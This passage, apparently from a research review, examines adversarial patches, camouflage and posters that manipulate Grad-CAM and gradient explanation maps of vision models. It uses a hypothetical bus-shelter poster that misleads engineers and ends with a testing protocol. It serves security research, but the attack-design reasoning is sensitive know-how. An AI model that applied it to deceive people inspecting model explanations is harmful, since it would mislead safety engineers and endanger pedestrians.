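The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the attacker's chosen class $t$. $\hat G^{\,t}$ is the Grad-CAM map for $t$, scaled so that its values add up to 1, and $M$ is the set of pixels in the patch. The sum is therefore the share of the map that lies inside the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that share.

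The patch covered 8.2% of the image, so a uniform map would have 8.2% of its total inside the patch. The main tests used ImageNet photographs, with a separate patch for each photograph. The last two rows of the table are for GAIN, a classifier whose training included object outlines to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate. The GAIN tests used PASCAL VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 classes.

| Model | Patch | Photographs given the target label | Share of map inside the patch |
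|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG-19 | Designed to stay dark | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | Designed to stay dark | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Designed to stay dark | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | Ordinary | 94.3% | 37.9% |
| GAIN | Designed to stay dark | 94.7% | 3.2% |

These are good results for an attacker. The extra term made the label attack less reliable on the three ImageNet models, but not on GAIN.

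The experiment also makes it easier to tell when a map is misleading than attacks that edit the whole image do. After a whole-image edit, a changed map may be correct, because the edit may have strengthened the evidence somewhere else. Here the attacker changed only the patch, so the patch must have caused the wrong label, and a map that is dark there is misleading.

Subramanya and colleagues report that the patches also stayed hidden in occlusion maps. On GAIN, the share of the occlusion map inside the patch fell from 80% to 32%. But 32% is almost four times the share in a uniform map, so an engineer using occlusion would probably still notice the patch.

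A poster has to work in many photographs, so the tests of universal patches are more relevant to a physical attack. For each PASCAL VOC class, the team optimised one patch on training photographs and tested it on others. The share of the map inside the patch was at most 3.7% for every class, and 19 of the 20 patches produced the target label at least 84% of the time. Two of the ordinary patches were also dark, with shares of 0% for "bus" and 1.1% for "potted plant", though nobody had designed them to be. A dark patch is therefore weak evidence that someone deliberately attacked the map.

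Moving the map's brightness to a chosen place seems harder. In one test, a patch in the top left corner was optimized to brighten the map in the top right. The top right's share of the map's brightness rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, about what it would be in a uniform map. This suited the team's aim of avoiding a suspicious dark hole at the patch, but it is far from making a chosen object the brightest thing in the map.

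The attacker at the bus shelter wants the reverse, which is to keep the labels correct while making the explanation map bright at the poster. Making the map bright there may be the easier part, since the ordinary patches attracted most of the map on all three ImageNet models even though no loss term rewarded this. But they did so by replacing the correct label, which the bus-shelter attacker has to avoid.

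The paper calls the attack practical because it changes only a small region. However, every test pasted the patch into an image file. The patch was never printed, had a fixed size and usually sat in the same corner, so the results don't show whether its effect on the map would persist if it were printed, seen in daylight, or viewed from a different distance or angle.

### Camouflage that scatters the map

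Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) brought printing into this line of work with *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, which used the explanation map to make cars hard to recognise. By "attention" they mean a Grad-CAM-type map, and their tasks were classification and object detection. They reasoned that different models have similar maps for the same object, so a camouflage that scatters one model's map might also fool other models.

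Their loss first finds the connected bright regions of the map for the car. If there are $K$ such regions, it computes

$$\mathcal{L}_d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{G_k}{N-N_k},$$

where $G_k$ is the sum of the map's values in region $k$, $N_k$ is the number of pixels in that region and $N$ is the number in the whole map. In a map of 100 pixels, a single region of 20 pixels with a value of 0.9 each gives 18/80, or 0.225. Two separate regions of five pixels with a value of 0.6 give only 3/95 each, so the loss falls to 0.032. Two further terms keep the camouflage close to a starting picture, such as a smiley face, and make it smooth. The loss has no term for the predicted label, so any misclassification comes from scattering the map.

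For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed the camouflage on a colour laser printer and stuck it to a toy car. They took 144 photographs of the car with a phone, from eight directions, at three angles and two distances, in three surroundings. They tested the photographs on classifiers other than the model that supplied the map during optimisation. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among three rival camouflages.

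| Classifier | No camouflage | Dual Attention Suppression | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 58.3% | 31.9% | 35.4% |
| VGG-19 | 40.3% | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 41.7% | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| DenseNet | 46.5% | 34.0% | 36.1% |

The printed camouflage clearly lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe it as significantly better than its rivals, but its lead over the strongest of them is only two to five photographs out of 144. The results for detectors varied more, with precision falling from 94% to 55% on Mask R-CNN but only from 100% to 92% on YOLOv5.

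Some of the drop in accuracy may not come from scattering the map. In simulation, Wang and colleagues also made a camouflage without the map term, optimised only to be smooth and stay close to the starting picture. It lowered ResNet-152's accuracy from 73.5% to 47.9%, while the full attack lowered it to 32.5%, so the camouflage without the map term accounted for more than 60% of the full attack's effect. The same camouflage raised accuracy on VGG-19 and DenseNet. The physical test had no such control, because the toy car had either no camouflage or an adversarial one.

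The photographs also don't establish whether the printed camouflage changed the maps, because the team used them only to test the models' predictions. The paper has pictures of maps before and after the attack, and the bright area is no longer on the car in the later ones, but it has no measurement of how the maps changed in the 144 photographs. The camouflage may well have scattered the maps, but it may also have fooled the classifiers simply because a car covered in an unusual pattern looks less like a car.

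### Attacks that optimise only the prediction

A later comparison is another reason for caution about the map-based approach. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested several car camouflages on the same simulated images. Averaged over three detectors, the map-based camouflage, Dual Attention Suppression, lowered average precision by 0.054, whereas random noise lowered it by 0.214. Dual Attention Suppression made almost no difference on Faster R-CNN, although Wang and colleagues had reported a drop of 24 percentage points in their own simulation. The two teams used differently trained copies of the detector, which may explain part of the gap. Dual Attention Suppression did better than noise on four of six other detectors and worse on two.

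The camouflage that Li and colleagues designed lowered average precision by 0.716. The loss used to optimise it penalises the detector's confidence and the overlap between the predicted box and the car, and adds terms for smoothness, printability and similarity to the background. No term involves the explanation map, so any change in the map would be a side effect. For an attacker who only wants to hide a car, attacking the prediction directly seems to work much better than attacking it through the map.

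*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attacks segmentation models with patches whose effect depends on a trigger. For example, a patch on a traffic sign might do nothing until someone places a traffic cone nearby or shines coloured light on it. For segmentation, the loss adds up two label errors, one for the image without the trigger and one with it. In digital tests on three segmentation models and two datasets of street scenes, the patches produced the intended labels under both conditions in 90% to 95% of cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that segmentation models are especially vulnerable to a separate trigger because they use surrounding pixels to label each pixel.

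That is relevant to the bus shelter, where a poster has to influence the explanation of a pedestrian standing next to it. The patches also show that one pattern can meet two requirements, producing correct labels in one situation and wrong labels in another. An explanation attack also has two requirements, but one of them concerns the map, which this loss does not include. The team tested printed patches on detection, classification and depth estimation, but not on segmentation. In the detection test, the success rate with the cone present fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as the cone moved away from the sign.

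### A printed decal on a vehicle

The study closest to the open question used segmentation, explanation maps and printing, but never all three in the same test. Shrestha and colleagues designed decals for the flat top of a vehicle to stop models from recognising it in drone images taken from almost directly overhead. They optimised each decal against a segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, and a detector, RetinaNet, at the same time. The images came from a simulated city with ten vehicles. The team used seven vehicles to optimise the decals and the other three, a box truck and two pickups, to test them in 2,534 views.

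They tested the decals on eleven models, running one of them, CLIPSeg, with three text prompts, for a total of thirteen conditions. An attack counts as successful if the model finds the vehicle without a decal but misses it with one. As a control, they applied an unoptimised decal of the same size with an ordinary cargo design. The table gives the success rates for the decal restricted to measured printer colours.

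| Model | Task | Optimised decal | Control decal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 0.768 | 0.173 | 0.596 |
| FCN-R50 | Segmentation | 0.193 | 0.012 | 0.181 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 0.127 | 0.001 | 0.127 |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | Segmentation | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | Segmentation | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.036 |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.017 |
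| CLIPSeg, "a car" | Prompted segmentation | 0.433 | 0.326 | 0.106 |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | Prompted segmentation | 0.421 | 0.370 | 0.051 |
| RetinaNet | Detection | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| FCOS | Detection | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.004 |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.005 |

The thirteenth condition, CLIPSeg with the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", has no success rate because the model never found the vehicle well enough in the first place. The high success rate for DeepLabv3 is also less impressive than it looks, because that model already performed poorly without the attack, finding the vehicle in only 678 of the 2,534 views without a decal.

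The controls greatly affect how the results should be interpreted. On FCOS, the unoptimised cargo design accounts for 92% of the apparent success, and on CLIPSeg it makes the model fail in about a third of cases. Shrestha and colleagues write that between half and nine tenths of the detectors' failures come from the mere presence of an object. Their own figures for Faster R-CNN give only 38%, but their general warning is sound.

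The optimised decal's measured advantage also depends on which harmless object serves as the control. On SegFormer-B0, a plain grey square of the same size had a success rate of 0.082, and the cargo design 0.001. The decal's advantage is therefore 0.127 over the cargo design but only 0.045 over the grey square. The cargo design may be an unusually mild control because it helps the model. It improved the segmentation in 98% of views of the box truck, whose blank roof SegFormer-B0 often missed.

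Shrestha and colleagues ran each optimisation three times and found that restricting the decal to printable colours had mixed effects. Compared with an evenly spaced palette, printable colours clearly made the decal stronger on three of the six ordinary segmentation models, by 0.120 on DeepLabv3, 0.041 on SegFormer-B0 and 0.005 on SegFormer-B2. They made it weaker by about 0.12 on CLIPSeg and slightly weaker on two detectors. Further tests on SegFormer-B0 ruled out the number of colours and their average strength as explanations. Three random palettes that matched the printer's in lightness, number of colours and average strength had success rates from 0.035 to 0.136, so the particular hues seem to matter.

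### Grad-CAM on the rendered vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues used Grad-CAM to investigate whether the decal draws the model's response away from the vehicle or removes the evidence for a vehicle underneath it. They computed maps for the "vehicle" class on rendered images with and without the decal. They used the maps only for inspection, not in the optimisation.

Without a decal, the bright area of the map covered the vehicle. With the decal, this area darkened where the decal was and did not move elsewhere. The decal region contained between 0 and 6% of the map's total. On the box truck, where the decal covered about 18% of the panel, the map changed little. The researchers conclude that the decal suppresses evidence rather than diverting it. For the two detectors for which such maps could be made, the bright areas missed the vehicle entirely, so the researchers sensibly draw no conclusion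 about detection.

It is unclear how much of this change the adversarial pattern caused, because the paper reports a control for every success rate but no Grad-CAM map for the control decal. A grey square also covers part of the vehicle, and the map might go just as dark beneath it. The 0 to 6% range is hard to interpret without the same region's share before the decal was applied. At a height of 40 m, the 2 m decal fills only about 0.14% of the image, so 6% would be far more than an even share of the whole image, even if it is less than an even share of the vehicle.

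The layer they chose limits the maps further. They computed Grad-CAM on SegFormer's last set of feature maps. In the model's standard design, the logit at each position $u$ is simply a weighted sum of those features plus a constant:

$$g_c(u)=b_c+\sum_k w_k^c F_u^k.$$

If the map explains a sum of vehicle logits, the Grad-CAM weight of each feature map is proportional to $w_k^c$, and the whole map reduces to

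$$L^c_u\propto\text{ReLU}\big(g_c(u)-b_c\big).$$

This map shows the vehicle logits themselves, apart from a constant and the removal of negative values. It goes dark under the decal whenever the decal lowers the logits there. It can't reveal an object that influences the vehicle's labels from a distance unless that object also has a high vehicle logit. The maps therefore add little to what the labels already show, and they could not have detected the kind of remote influence that matters at the bus shelter, although a map from an earlier layer might have.

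The labels do give some evidence about remote influence. Over the whole test set, the decal removed the vehicle label from 11.1% of the visible vehicle pixels underneath it and only 1.9% of those outside it. To test whether a stronger effect was possible, Shrestha and colleagues chose 24 views of the two pickups and optimised a separate patch for each. They compared these with universal patches, which were meant to work on every vehicle and from every height.

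| Patch | Vehicle pixels removed under the patch | Vehicle pixels removed outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Universal, unrestricted | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| One view only, printable | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| One view only, unrestricted | 48.4% | 47.0% |

A patch can change many labels outside its own area, but it loses most of this reach when it has to work in many views. The single-view patches did not have to withstand simulated printing or changes of viewpoint, so Shrestha and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit rather than a workable attack. A poster at a fixed bus shelter has to work for fewer vehicles and placements than a universal decal, but it still has to work as the camera approaches. These results concern labels, and nobody has measured whether a patch's reach on an explanation map shrinks in the same way.

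### The photographs

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal and stuck it to two die-cast model vehicles. A small model photographed up close can cover as many pixels as a real vehicle photographed from a drone. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, under three kinds of lighting. They used the known length of each model to calculate the drone height that each photograph represented, which ranged from 11.6 to 49 m. For 21 of the pairs, this height was within the range used in the simulation.

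RetinaNet detected the vehicle in all 21 of those pairs, both with and without the decal. With no successes in 21 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the decal's success rate is 0.133. In simulation, the success rate for views from almost overhead was 0.121, though Shrestha and colleagues don't specify which model this figure is for. They conclude that the test detected no transfer but, because 0.121 is below the bound, can't rule out that the printed decal works as well as the simulated one.

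That conclusion is suitably modest, but the test is even weaker than the bound suggests. Across all views in the simulation, the decal succeeded against RetinaNet in only 5.1% of cases. At that rate, 21 independent attempts would produce about one success on average, and none a third of the time, even if printing did not weaken the attack. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions, so they contain less information than 21 independent attempts would. The decal did succeed once, in a close-up that represented a height below the simulated range. RetinaNet's score for the vehicle fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Each comparison was with a bare vehicle, so even this success might have come from covering part of the vehicle rather than from the pattern.

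The team had hoped to score segmentation on the same photographs, but the segmentation model failed even without the decal. It outlined the bare vehicle adequately in only 5 of the 24 photographs, compared with 1,800 of the 2,534 simulated views. Its accuracy was worst in the closest shots, where IoU was at most 0.02, while the detector still found nearly every vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the die-cast vehicles filled too much of the frame, or that their metal looks too different from the rendered vehicles in the training images. An explanation attack has to leave a correct labelling unchanged, but 19 of the 24 photographs had no adequate labelling to preserve.

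## Could a manipulated explanation map survive real viewing conditions?

An explanation map changes from one photograph to the next even when nobody has tampered with the scene. A manipulation has to persist through those changes, and an engineer can recognise it only if its effect on the map differs from this ordinary variation.

### How much do maps change when nobody attacks?

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, measured this for classifiers. Their main results used ResNet-50 and 391 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They changed each photograph's colours, or rotated, scaled or shifted it, in small steps. At each step they correlated the new map with the original one, after moving the original to match the photograph. They chose the range of each alteration so that the average probability of the correct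 class fell by at least 10% at one end.

The table gives the stability of the maps divided by the stability of the predictions. A score of 1 means the map was as stable as the prediction. The last three rows show versions of LRP with different rules for passing scores backwards.

| Method | Brightness | Saturation | Rotation | Scaling | Shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.468 | 0.354 | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.246 |
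| Gradient times input | 0.330 | 0.343 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.245 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.546 | 0.209 | 0.229 | 0.327 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.449 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.005 | 0.994 | 0.819 | 0.866 | 0.875 |
| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.923 | 1.038 | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.792 |
| LRP, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.632 | 0.832 | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.532 |
| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.662 | 0.972 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.706 |

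The predictions stayed fairly stable over these ranges, so the scores are close to average correlations. The plain gradient map of a rotated photograph therefore had an average correlation of only about 0.12 with the original map. For almost every method, changes in position and size lowered the scores more than changes in colour did, which matters for a camera in a moving car. Training the network on altered images made almost no difference.

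These correlations probably overstate the change a person would notice. A gradient map is speckled, so a misalignment of a single pixel can ruin the correlation while the broad pattern stays in place. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly found that random noise changed the top-ranked pixels but not the overall shape of the map. High scores can also mislead. Tětková and Hansen point out that guided backpropagation and deconvolution depend little on the model and partly reconstruct the photograph. A map that mostly redraws the photograph's edges will be stable, but the engineer will learn little about the model from it.

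Grad-CAM is missing from that comparison. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, tested it and six other methods on convolutional and transformer classifiers with five datasets. They altered the images, for example by blurring them, rotating them or changing their contrast. They counted it as a success if the map stayed similar when the prediction stayed the same, or if the map changed when the prediction changed. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two results, so a method whose maps never change scores zero. Grad-CAM did best overall. In one example, its map stayed on a dog's nose after the image's tones were adjusted, while other methods did worse. But its maps varied too little on datasets with fine distinctions, so some of its stability may come from the coarseness of its maps.

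A comparison on street scenes seems to suggest the opposite. In *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*, Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024) changed the brightness of Cityscapes images from Zurich. They computed maps for "car" and "person" with Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, feature ablation and LIME. The last two methods remove parts of the image and record the effect. The table gives the average difference between the mean values of the maps for the original and altered images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

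| Method | Car | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| LIME | 0.194 | 0.389 |
| Feature ablation | 0.199 | 0.351 |

By this measure, the plain gradient is the most stable method and varies much less than Grad-CAM. However, the mean value of a map does not depend on where its bright areas are. If all the brightness moved from the pedestrian to the poster, the mean would stay the same and the map would get a perfect score of 0. The mean of a gradient map also cannot change much, because most of its values are close to zero.

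Mastroianni and Sager-Müller's study is more useful as a guide to which maps people would choose. They found that the gradient maps had very few bright pixels on cars and people, rejected the method as hard to interpret, and recommended Grad-CAM. If other engineers agree, people reviewing street scenes would not normally use the kind of map that Gipiskis, Chiaro and colleagues manipulated in image files.

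Disagreements like this are hard to avoid without a standard measure. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups and concluded that the field has no agreed protocol.

### Why a stable prediction doesn't guarantee a stable map

A map can change even if the model's output stays exactly the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this with a small network for handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value, which moved the range from 0–1 to −1–0. They then changed the biases $b$ in the network's first layer to cancel the shift $m$:

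$$b_2=b_1-w\cdot m.$$

The two networks have the same outputs and gradients, so their plain gradient maps are identical. Their gradient-times-input maps differ because the formula includes the pixel value. A pixel with a gradient of 3 and a value of 0.2 scores 0.6 before the shift. After the shift, its value is −0.8 and its score is −2.4. Integrated gradients changed when the reference was an image of zeros, but not when it was a black image whose values shifted with the input.

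This experiment isolates the variation that comes from the explanation method. Outdoors, the network's biases stay fixed when the light changes, so the change can also alter the gradients. Kindermans and colleagues used a patterned shift to make a pattern of their choice appear in some maps, but that required a matching change to the network, which a poster designer can't make.

When the camera moves, the explanation map should move with the scene. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, call an explanation invariant if it stays the same when the input is transformed, and equivariant if it undergoes the same transformation. They prove that gradient maps are equivariant when the transformation only rearranges pixels and leaves the classifier's output exactly the same.

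Their argument extends to segmentation if the logits and the set $A$ both move with the picture. Let $T$ be the rearrangement and $TA$ the moved set of pixels. Then

$$g_{c,TA}(Tx)=g_{c,A}(x)\ \text{ for every } x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad G_{TA}(Tx,c)=T\,G_A(x,c).$$

If the engineer leaves $A$ where it was, the equality no longer holds and the new map explains a different part of the scene.

A real camera doesn't meet these conditions. The bus shelter grows as the car approaches, nearby objects shift against distant ones, and the sensor records new pixel values instead of rearranging the old ones. Segmentation models also follow such movements only approximately, and even a small error in the prediction can come with a large error in the map. In one of Crabbé and van der Schaar's tests, a network's predictions remained almost invariant throughout training, while its gradients lost their equivariance.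 For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a logit changes the logit by at most 0.01, but it can change the slope by 10.

In harsh conditions the labels fail as well. *Instant Video Models* (2025) tested DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation model, on street scenes from a computer game. The model labelled 88.8% of pixels correctly when the images were slightly warped, but only 31.3% with JPEG artefacts and 30.0% with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, so the corruption must have been severe. When the labels fail this badly, the attacker has no correct labelling to preserve, and a predicted mask no longer shows where the pedestrian is. It is therefore only worth asking whether a manipulated map survives in conditions where the model works without an attack.

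### The case against survival

None of these studies tested whether a manipulated map survives a change in viewing conditions. The arguments for and against survival are therefore inferences, and the accompanying calculations are rough estimates.

The edits that Gipiškis made to image files were tiny. With all three loss terms, the mean squared change was $1.98\times10^{-6}$ for the peaches and $6.22\times10^{-6}$ for the drone images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change in units of one 8-bit grey level is

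$$255\sqrt{1.98\times10^{-6}}\approx0.36\qquad\text{and}\qquad255\sqrt{6.22\times10^{-6}}\approx0.64.$$

The scale from 0 to 1 is an assumption. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, like the drone model's backbone, often take inputs with a range more than four times as wide. On that scale, the drone figure would be only about 0.14 of a grey level. The changes may also be uneven. If only 1% of the pixel values changed, they would have changed by about 3.6 grey levels in the peach images and 6.4 in the drone images.

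Edits this small might be lost when the image is saved. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so if the original image had whole values, rounding removes any change of less than half a level. If the changes follow a bell curve, rounding would erase about 84% of them in the peach images and 57% in the drone images. Anyone with the models could easily check how this affects the maps. Printing and photographing the image would disrupt the edits far more than rounding.

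Camera noise would not necessarily defeat an attack, even if the noise is much larger than the attack's changes to the image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, is 14 times as large as the typical change to a peach image. But the effects of random noise mostly cancel out, whereas an attack coordinates its changes. In the single-bend model with equal weights, coordinated changes of 0.36 grey levels to the 110,592 values in a peach image would move the network's sum over 20 times as far as this noise typically would.

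A manipulated map is less likely to survive if the edited image lies close to a bend in the model's output, because the sharp curvature that lets a small edit change the map also lets noise change it back. In the two-pixel model, where the logit is the larger of $x_1$ on the pedestrian and $x_2$ on the poster, the attacked input (1.00, 1.01) favours the poster by only 0.01. If each pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the map highlights the poster in 64% of frames and the pedestrian in 36%. Without the attack, the percentages are reversed. In both cases, an engineer reviewing the video would see the bright spot jump back and forth.

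A digital attacker has good reason to stop this close to the bend, because the loss Gipiškis used penalises every change to the image. Going further past the bend would add to the penalty without improving the explanation map for the one photograph being attacked.

In segmentation, a change of viewpoint also changes the sum of logits that the map explains. With a focal length of 711 pixels, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall covers about 270 pixels at 40 m and 4,300 at 10 m, so the map at 10 m explains a sum of 16 times as many logits. Contributions that cancelled in the smaller sum may not cancel in the larger one, and even the ranking of the pedestrian and the poster could change. The poster's designer has to find one pattern that works at every distance, although the set $A$, and therefore the map, is different at each.

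### The case for survival

Much of the case against survival concerns faint edits and plain gradient maps. A poster can change its own part of the image far more strongly than a faint edit does. Suppose a 1.2 m square poster has a pattern that differs from a plain poster by 50 grey levels in every colour. At 10 m it spans 85 pixels, and its squared changes add up to about 360 times the total for an average drone image in the dissertation. At 40 m the ratio is still 22. This comparison overstates the poster's advantage, because a digital attacker can choose the most sensitive pixels anywhere in the image, and the pedestrian's logits may hardly depend on the poster's pixels.

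If they do depend on them, a strong pattern can move the image well past the bend. The poster in the two-pixel model can't lower $x_1$, which stays at 1.01, but it can raise $x_2$ to 1.11, giving a margin of 0.10. This also raises the "person" logit from 1.01 to 1.11, so the label doesn't change. With the same noise, the map points to the poster in more than 99.9% of frames. Fog with a visibility of 200 m would reduce contrast at 40 m to about 55%, and the map would still point to the poster in 97% of frames.

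A larger margin also makes the map more accurate. With $x_2$ at 1.11, covering the poster lowers the logit by 9%. With $x_2$ at 3, covering it lowers the logit by two thirds, so the map correctly shows that the logit depends mainly on the poster. An attacker who wants a reliable effect may have to give the poster real influence over the pedestrian's logits. The engineer would still be wrong to assume that the model usually behaves this way.

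The argument from curvature also has a gap. It shows that the output must bend sharply somewhere between the original image and the altered one, but the output may bend little at the altered image itself. EOT favours such regions, because a pattern that works only close to a sharp bend will fail in many of the simulated views and get a poor average. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues found that attacks on the plain gradient had less effect on maps averaged over noisy copies of the image, which suggests that edits designed without noise often end up close to a bend. That result doesn't show how well an attack would work if it included noise from the start. It is also unclear whether a poster, which controls only part of the image, could reach a region where a segmentation model's output bends little.

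Coarse maps improve the attacker's chances. Grad-CAM averages gradients over a whole feature map, so fluctuations at single positions tend to cancel. Daroya and colleagues' results fit this, but they concern the stability of maps around ordinary images, and maps around a manipulated image could be less stable. Subramanya and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their universal patches kept a classifier's Grad-CAM map dark at the patch, even in photographs not used to design the patches. One pattern can therefore control a coarse map across many scenes, at least in image files and at a fixed size.

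The map's coarse resolution also limits the attacker. Suppose each position in the chosen layer covers 32 by 32 pixels. When the car is 40 m away, a poster 2 m from the pedestrian appears 36 pixels from them in the image. That is about one position, so the map can barely separate the two. At 10 m, they are more than four positions apart. The attack on the bus-shelter map would therefore start to matter only when the car was fairly close.

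How easily a map can be manipulated also depends on the layer it comes from. The analysis of SegFormer's final features showed that a Grad-CAM map can be little more than a picture of the class logits. For the poster to appear brighter than the pedestrian in such a map, its "person" logit must be higher than the pedestrian's. The logit for the poster's own class must be higher still, or its label will change to "person". Meeting both requirements in every view would be difficult. Maps from earlier layers don't have this direct link to the labels and may be easier to manipulate.

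Finally, a map can mislead without matching a target exactly. At the bus shelter, the poster only has to be brighter than the pedestrian on the map. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which people trusted predictions more readily when they came with an explanation, often without examining it carefully. They add that people can't confidently tell whether an unexpected explanation comes from a faulty method or a flawed model. An engineer who sees the bright poster in a few frames might well blame the model.

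### What would a surviving manipulation have to achieve?

The attacker's two requirements, a map near its target and labels that hardly change, can be combined into one expectation over viewing conditions. This is a proposal built from the digital attack and EOT, not an established measure:

$$S(p)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{D(h_v(p),h_v^t)\le\tau\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{Dice}_v(p)\ge\kappa\}\Big].$$

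Here $p$ is the pattern on the poster, $v$ is one viewing condition (a combination of light, weather, distance, angle and camera noise), and $V$ is the range of conditions that matter. The map for the pedestrian in that view is $h_v(p)$, scaled to sum to 1, and $h_v^t$ is the attacker's target. The distance $D$ between them must be at most $\tau$. $\text{Dice}_v(p)$ compares the labels with those for a plain poster in the same view and must be at least $\kappa$. Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise, so $S(p)$ is the share of views in which the attack meets both requirements.

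The map has to reach its target and the labels have to hold in the same view. If each happens in 60% of views, both may happen together in as few as 20%. The map also has to look right in single frames, because those are what the engineer looks at. If it highlights the poster in 64% of frames and the pedestrian in the rest, the average map is stronger on the poster, but the engineer still sees the pedestrian highlighted in 36% of frames.

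The target has to allow for natural variation. If the criterion required a correlation of 0.8 with the target, plain gradient maps would usually fail under rotation even if the target were their own original map, since Tětková and Hansen found a typical correlation of about 0.12. For such maps, a better test is whether the poster's share of the total exceeds the pedestrian's. A plain poster will sometimes pass that test by chance, so $S(p)$ means little until one subtracts the same figure for a plain poster.

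The result also depends heavily on $V$. A fixed traffic camera films the shelter from one distance and angle, and only the light, weather and people change. A car's camera films it from every distance from 50 m to 5 m. A pattern could have a high $S(p)$ for the traffic camera and a value near zero for the car's camera.

### Which manipulations are most likely to survive?

Faint edits to a whole image are the least likely to survive. Nobody can print them onto a street, and if the grey-level estimate is right, saving the image may weaken them. A poster designed to reproduce a detailed target in a plain gradient map is also unlikely to work for a moving camera, since even unmanipulated gradient maps don't keep their detail when the image rotates or changes size.

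Scattering a gradient map should be much easier, but it would achieve little. These maps vary so much on their own that an engineer might not notice the change, and an engineer who did could not easily attribute it to the poster. Scattering a Grad-CAM map would be more noticeable because the undisturbed map is more stable.

The most plausible candidate is a large, boldly patterned poster that shifts the highlighting in a coarse map towards or away from itself. It would have the best chance close to a fixed camera, in even light, with a map from one of the network's earlier layers. Keeping the poster dark on the map may be easier than making it bright, because it then only has to avoid activating the features that count towards "person", rather than stand out alongside a real pedestrian.

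An ordinary photograph of a person might brighten the map better than any optimised pattern. Segmentation models learn to recognise people at many distances and in many kinds of light, so the features it activates should survive printing and filming. The difficulty is that the model may well label the person in the photograph as a person too.

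## How should a physical attack on explanation maps be tested?

Suppose a research team has designed a poster to make the explanation map for a nearby pedestrian highlight the poster instead. One street photograph whose map highlights the poster would prove very little. A plain poster might have had the same effect, the labels might have changed too, or the team might have searched through dozens of photographs and network layers to find that map. A sound test has to rule out these possibilities, and much of that work comes before the team prints the poster.

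### What to decide beforehand

The team first states what the attacker knows. It can reasonably start with an attacker who has the model's weights and knows the explanation method, the pixel set $A$, the camera and the location. If that attacker fails, one who knows less will probably fail too. If the attack succeeds, the team can repeat the test, first withholding the explanation method from the attacker and then the model.

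The attacker's goal should specify how the explanation map must change, so that an attack can clearly fail. For example, the goal could be that the poster scores higher than the pedestrian while the labels stay the same. Requiring only that the map change is too weak, because maps differ between photographs even without an attack.

The team then fixes everything that determines the map: the explanation method, the layer, the class, $A$, and whether negative scores count. With three layers, two choices of $A$ and four similarity measures, there are 24 ways to score the same photographs. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't real, the chance that at least one would do so is 71%. The actual chance would be lower because the 24 results are related, but reporting only the best one would still be misleading. Publishing the choices before taking the first photograph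 prevents this.

For $A$, someone should outline the pedestrian by hand in each photograph, so that a shift in the model's mask can't change the map.

### Start with image files

There is little point in printing a pattern that has no effect when pasted into image files, but the failure may only mean that the attack was weak. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) argue in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* that researchers need to run several different attacks, each for many iterations, before calling a segmentation model robust. Their attacks on a network's internal features were crucial in showing that some models that had seemed robust were not. A test of Grad-CAM should include such attacks because Grad-CAM builds its maps from internal features.

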